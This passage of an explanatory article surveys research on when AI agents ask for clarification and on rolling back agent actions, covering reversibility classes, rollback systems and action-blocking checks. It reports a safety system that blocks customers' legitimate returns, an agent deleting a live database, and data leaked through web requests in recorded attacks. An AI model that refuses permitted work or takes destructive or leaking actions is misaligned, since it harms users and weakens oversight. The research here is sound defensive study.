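An agent can also choose when a human steps in, by pausing to ask. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Others were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic doesn't know whether these were the right moments to stop, or whether all the questions were necessary.

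Claude may pause less often now, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. With auto mode as the default, users therefore see fewer approval requests and fewer clarifying questions. Fewer questions may reduce fatigue, but they also make the agent more likely to work for an hour on a wrong assumption.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured when an answer helps an agent most. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. For a set of short tasks (6 to 20 actions each), the table shows the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

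| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

In runs this short, the 10% point comes at the first or second action. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but by the 70% point learning it no longer helped. This makes sense because the goal affects nearly every action, while the choice of data affects only some.

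Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, and that late answers of any kind are worse than none, but their other results don't support such a general claim. On code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a run succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% without it. On simulated office work, agents rarely succeeded whatever they knew, so timing made no clear difference. The goal figures in the table also come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

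The researchers then let three models decide for themselves whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. Every task lacked some information.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. That is plausible for questions about the goal, but these sessions used the office tasks, where learning the goal early had not helped. The clearer finding is that the models often didn't ask at all, so an engineer can't rely on an agent to raise every doubt. Newer models may do better.

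### Choosing for each action

The engineer can choose between the two approaches at each step of the migration, based on how much time she would have to correct a mistake. She can let the agent copy and check the records, and interrupt if necessary, but it should wait for her approval before the traffic switch, the deletion and the emails.

She then answers three requests instead of hundreds, but the paid testers' results suggest that fewer requests won't be enough. Each request also has to show the action's effect, such as how many unmatched records a deletion would destroy, and not just the command.

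Before the agent starts, she should review its plan and have it ask about anything unclear in the goal. If she waits until after the copy to mention that customers' old invoices have to move too, the agent may have to repeat much of the work.

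## How far can rollback make up for a late intervention?

A stop that comes too late to prevent an action may still leave time to undo it. If the agent deletes the old database at 14:04 but a backup survives for a week, the engineer has a week to restore the records, not just four minutes to prevent the deletion. Rollback moves the deadline from when the agent acts to when nobody can reverse the effect. The extra time depends on the action, on what other people do in the meantime, and on whether someone has prepared a way to undo it.

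Rollback has to deal separately with the agent's context and the outside world. The context is the record of instructions, tool results and reasoning that the model reads before each step. Software can always cut it back to an earlier point, because it is only data, but this doesn't undo the agent's changes to outside systems such as databases, inboxes and bank accounts.

### Four classes of action

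*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what can be done about their effects on the outside world.

| Class | What it means | Example | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | Checking the copy |
| Exactly reversible | Another action restores the earlier state | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Making the copy |
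| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Telling customers that the move is complete |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for the effect, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data | Deleting the old database when the new copy is faulty |

The paper's name for the first class is "idempotent", which here means read-only. Elsewhere in computing, an idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent in that sense, but it is not read-only, and someone may need to undo it.

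How reversible an action is depends on the situation as well as the command. The traffic switch can be reversed exactly only until the first new order arrives. Deleting the old database is irreversible if the new copy is faulty, but if the copy is complete, the old database could be restored from it.

### Where to roll back to

When a correction arrives, the agent could start again from the beginning, which is safe but throws away good work. Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as the first conflict. Their procedure has three steps:

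1. Starting with the oldest, a language model examines the compensable and irreversible actions until it finds one that conflicts with the corrected request.
2. The program undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it.
3. It cuts the context back to just before the conflicting action, and the agent makes a new plan from there.

The cost they want to minimise is:

cost of rollback = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

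They make three assumptions:

- Whether the run up to some point fits the corrected request depends only on the compensable and irreversible actions in it.
- Going further back never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going further back never discards less work.

Suppose the first conflicting action is step 7. Any rollback point later than the end of step 6 keeps that action, so it doesn't satisfy the request. Under the assumptions about compensation and discarded work, no earlier point is better. The end of step 6 is therefore an optimal choice. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it is the only optimal choice, but their assumptions allow ties.

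Suppose the agent has copied the records (120 minutes), checked them (30 minutes), switched the traffic (2 minutes) and emailed the customers (10 minutes), and is waiting a day before deleting the original records. The engineer then learns that the website must stay on the old database until Monday. Moving the newest orders back and redirecting the traffic takes 15 minutes, sending a correction takes 10, and deleting the copy would take 3.

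| Roll back to | Compensation and undoing | Discarded work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the switch | – | – | Doesn't satisfy the request |
| After the check | 25 min | 12 min | 37 min |
| The start | 28 min | 162 min | 190 min |

The rule picks the point after the check and saves about two and a half hours. But the agent can't simply resume from there on Monday, because the old database will have taken new orders since the check, making it out of date. The procedure has the agent plan from the current state, so the agent can find this out if it looks.

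The rule does worse when the copy itself is faulty. Making the copy was exactly reversible, so the search for conflicts skips it and stops at the switch. The agent then resumes with the faulty copy in place, and its context still contains its old conclusion that the mismatched records are harmless. Zhai and colleagues consider their first assumption a reasonable approximation because a model can rethink its plan after the rollback. An engineer who knows that the copy is the problem should go back further than the rule suggests.

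The rule also discards everything after the conflict, including actions that were fine. If the agent had written a useful report between the switch and the emails, keeping it might take less work than writing it again.

### What rollback recovered

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3, split equally among seven ways of responding to a correction. The agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip, or write and publish a report. As soon as it took its first compensable or irreversible action, a program sent a correction that contradicted what it had just done. For example, after the agent sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, the correction asked for an outdoor barbecue. A second copy of the model scored the result from 1 to 5, using the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's own account. InterruptBench, by comparison, measured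 only whether agents completed the corrected task.

| Response to the correction | Quality (1–5) | Discarded steps | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 117 |
| Rollback to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 137 |
| Agent told, nothing undone | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137 |
| Correction ignored | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110 |

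Agents that ignored the correction scored 1.8 points lower than agents that knew it from the start. Telling the agent about the correction recovered 44% of that loss, and also rolling back its work recovered 60%. A full restart recovered 66%, so none of these fully made up for the late correction. The difference between rollback and restart could be chance. Over a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval ranged from rollback being 0.27 points worse than restart to 0.05 points better.

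Few steps were discarded, mostly because of the study's design. The correction always came right after the first conflicting action, so there was never more than one action to undo, and the scenarios put at least eight harmless steps before that action. The rule also saved less than one might expect from the 0.78, since its runs were only 9% shorter than full restarts and used 17% more tokens.

Rollback helped most when the correction ruled out something the agent had already done. With new restrictions, such as a budget limit, quality was 2.72 with rollback and 1.92 when the agent only received the correction. With added requirements, such as inviting another department, it was 3.60 with rollback and 3.63 without, probably because additions often leave earlier actions valid.

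For rollback to help, the agent also has to plan well afterwards. In 60 runs per method with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the correction (2.08). A full restart scored 2.48, and giving the agent the correction from the start scored 3.74.

Zhai and colleagues varied when the correction came, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When it came before the first compensable or irreversible action, neither rollback nor a full restart wasted any work. When it came after all such actions, rollback still saved work, discarding 2.1 steps compared with 7.7 for a full restart, but the quality of the result was about the same for every method (2.9 to 3.1). Because no real model took part, these runs are better evidence about the procedure than about agents.

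### Undoing the newest action first

The published procedure undoes the agent's actions from oldest to newest, whereas databases undo the newest first. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into smaller ones, each paired with a compensating action. If the fourth transaction fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies sagas to agents, also works in reverse order.

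Suppose an agent creates a folder and saves a file in it. If the rollback program undoes the oldest action first, it tries to delete the folder, and an ordinary delete command fails because the folder isn't empty. A forced deletion would remove the folder and everything in it, including any file a colleague has added since. If the program undoes the newest action first, it deletes the agent's file and then the folder. If the folder also contains a colleague's file, an ordinary delete command fails at the second step and that file survives.

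If the agent did *a* and then *b*, the program has to undo *b* before *a*, unless the two actions don't affect each other. The main experiment could not expose an error in the undo order because it never left more than one action to undo. Running the loop backwards is an easy fix.

Sagas also assume that each small transaction either takes full effect or has no effect, but an agent's step can stop halfway. The engineer therefore still has to halt the agent and find out what took effect before compensating for anything.

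### Counting tools instead of actions

Zhai and colleagues also propose a way to predict how hard a task will be to correct. Let ρ be the share of available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. They state that a run of *n* steps should contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs.

The formula holds only if the agent uses its tools evenly. If four of an agent's ten tools are compensable or irreversible, the formula gives at least 40 such actions in 100 steps. But an agent with those tools might read files 98 times and send only two emails, or it might send 90.

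The experiment does not follow the formula. In its hardest setting, ρ was 0.25, so the first eight steps should have contained at least six compensable or irreversible actions, but they were designed to contain none. Even an accurate count of these actions would overstate how much compensation is needed, because an action needs compensation only if it conflicts with the correction.

For the migration, when the agent uses the risky tools matters more than which tools it has. If it leaves the emails and the deletion until last, the engineer can easily correct any earlier step.

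### Agents that rewind themselves

Two systems from 2026 start the recovery without a person. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents a "rewind" command. The system saves the context and the files in the agent's workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint and adds the note.

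The researchers tested rewinding on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement to it. With GPT-5.4, agents that could rewind completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for agents that could only continue from their current state.

| What the system restores or keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
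| Files, context and the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, because the agent then has a wrong picture of the files, which still contain its later changes. Restoring the files but leaving the failed attempt in the context lost most of the benefit of rewinding both.

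In one task, agents had to repair a library for astronomical images and list a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged. The agent without rewind ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. It made replacements, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library each time, and failed all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the command, kept the repairs and finished the task.

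These tasks suited rollback because the checking program reliably reported that something was wrong and almost everything that mattered was in the workspace. Engineers can't count on such reliable reports. Zhuang and colleagues state that the system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It restores the results of those made before the checkpoint from a log, which avoids repeating them. Those made after the checkpoint remain in effect, and the agent may make them again.

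Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, described a related system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, in September. Either the agent asks for a review of its progress or the system schedules one. The same model then decides whether to roll back. By default the next scheduled review comes after four to eight steps, sooner if the last one found cause for concern:

steps until next review = 4 + (1 − urgency) × 4

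Urgency here ranges from 0 to 1. If the model decides to roll back, it identifies the part of the run that caused the problem and picks the latest checkpoint in that part where the obstacle is absent. The agent keeps general lessons, such as which door is locked, but not claims about the state it abandoned, such as which objects it was carrying.

On ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks without the system and 76.8% with it. It completed 70.5% with the lessons but no rollback, and 69.4% with rollback but no lessons. Across three sets of tasks and three models, the system beat the best alternative by 3 to 7 percentage points on average.

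More frequent intervention clearly didn't guarantee better results. The agent completed 73.4% of tasks when only it could ask for a review, and 74.5% when reviews came only on a fixed schedule. Combining the two led to more reviews and rollbacks than the full system, but the agent completed only 69.0% of tasks. The differences are small enough that the exact ranking is uncertain.

### When others have changed things since

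Like an old approval, a late rollback may meet changes that other people or programs have made in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, tested what happens then. In one set of tests an agent edited a text file, a colleague made a later edit, and a program tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

- Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work every time.
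- Restoring it only if nobody had touched it since protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place.
- Comparing the original, the agent's version and the current one removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program made no change and left the decision to a person.

The same problem appeared in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action restored the database to exactly its original state but also deleted that row. This rollback would pass a test that only compares the result with the starting point.

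A late rollback can also undo the wrong change. In Git, which records versions of software, a common command removes the latest saved change from the current version. If a colleague has saved a change after the agent's, the command removes the colleague's change and leaves the agent's in place. An engineer who rolls back late should therefore specify which change to undo, rather than asking for the latest one, and check what has happened since.

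Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The tests used small artificial examples chosen to check particular claims, so they don't show how often rollback fails in practice.

### Checking for a way back first

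Since some effects are permanent, a system can ask whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it. *POLAR*, from October 2026, blocks actions that have no good way back. For each type of task, a person writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others and how much each compensation loses. The program looks for a sequence that would undo the proposed action, scores every step from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest score:

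score of the sequence = min(scores of its steps)

A score below 0.80 blocks the action, so a single irreversible step blocks the whole sequence. But the formula doesn't add losses together, so three compensations that each lose a tenth of the value get the same score as one.

Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It raised the task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the small model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the shop, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and the system often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

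Even the airline gains may not come from judging whether changes can be reversed. A stripped-down version that couldn't find an inverse for any change, and so blocked nearly all of them, gained as much as the full version (0.087 against 0.080). Blocking most changes may help weak models because they often make wrong ones. The score also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm.

Waghmare and Sufi leave the decision to a person. They sort actions by reversibility into five classes instead of four, adding one for effects that take a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair. By default, their program requests approval before any action that isn't read-only or exactly restorable. Replayed on 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have led to 1,895. Sorting actions by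 reversibility therefore didn't reduce the number of requests, though it could help the reviewer see which ones deserve more care.

| System | What it does | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the first conflict | Undoes the conflicting action and everything after it | The user's correction, which a program sent in the experiment |
| AgentRewind | Restores files and context | The agent |
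| Rollback-Induced Reflection | Restores the environment and context, and keeps lessons | The agent's request or a scheduled review by the model |
| POLAR | Blocks actions without a good way back | An automatic check before the action |
| Waghmare and Sufi's classes | Ask a person before actions that are hard to undo | An automatic check, after which a person decides |

None of these experiments had a person notice a mistake and start the rollback. They show what recovery can achieve once it starts, but not how long a person would take to start it.

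### One action in 125

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. The estimate comes from 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, which Claude classified one at a time. It has several weaknesses:

- Claude saw each call in its own context but not the whole run. Deleting a backup and deleting the original may each look recoverable, while together they destroy the data.
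- Runs with many small steps, such as programming, count for more than runs with a few important ones.
- Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations.
- People disagree about what counts. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable.

Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of 536 tools (21.5%) as irreversible, a much higher share than for calls. The two figures cover different tools and use different definitions, but they are consistent with agents using some tools more than others. The tool labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI, agreeing with 75 and rating 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels did.

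Even at a rate of 0.8%, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one irreversible action if these actions were spread at random. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs contain none and others contain several.

A single action that rollback can't undo can do more damage than all the others combined. At PocketOS, one request deleted the live database, and restoring every file the agent had edited that day would not have brought it back. An average over all actions is a poor measure of this kind of loss.

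Even when an action is reversible in principle, rollback also requires a means of reversing it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks between sessions. Only 27, or 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that this stored information had affected. None reported how often recovery worked, or what it cost, after the information had become corrupted.

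The low number is more striking because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback. But the 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and older research on human memory, so the figure does not measure how many agent products lack an undo function. It also concerns mistakes that persist between sessions, whereas AgentRewind and Rollback-Induced Reflection repair mistakes within one task. Together with Anthropic's estimate, the figure suggests that most agent actions could be undone in principle, but that researchers have built and tested few ways to undo them, at least for mistakes that outlast a session.

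#### Information that has got out

Rollback fails most clearly after a disclosure, because restoring a file doesn't change what someone has already read or copied. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate delivery of information to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Compensation can still limit the harm. If an agent posts a password in public, the company can replace the password, and the leaked one becomes useless. If the agent sends a patient's medical record to the wrong person, the company can't replace the leaked information. It can ask the recipient to delete the record, but can't check whether copies remain.

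Even a read-only action can disclose confidential data, because an agent may put the data in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's program therefore asks for approval before web requests to unapproved sites once the agent has read data. It would have asked for approval before the responsible action in all 29 recorded attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule that required approval only before changes would have done so in 18, and the other 11 all involved web requests.

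In the migration, a second email can correct a wrong link. If the first email showed each customer someone else's address, a second can include an apology but can't undo the disclosure, so the engineer has to catch that mistake before the agent sends anything.
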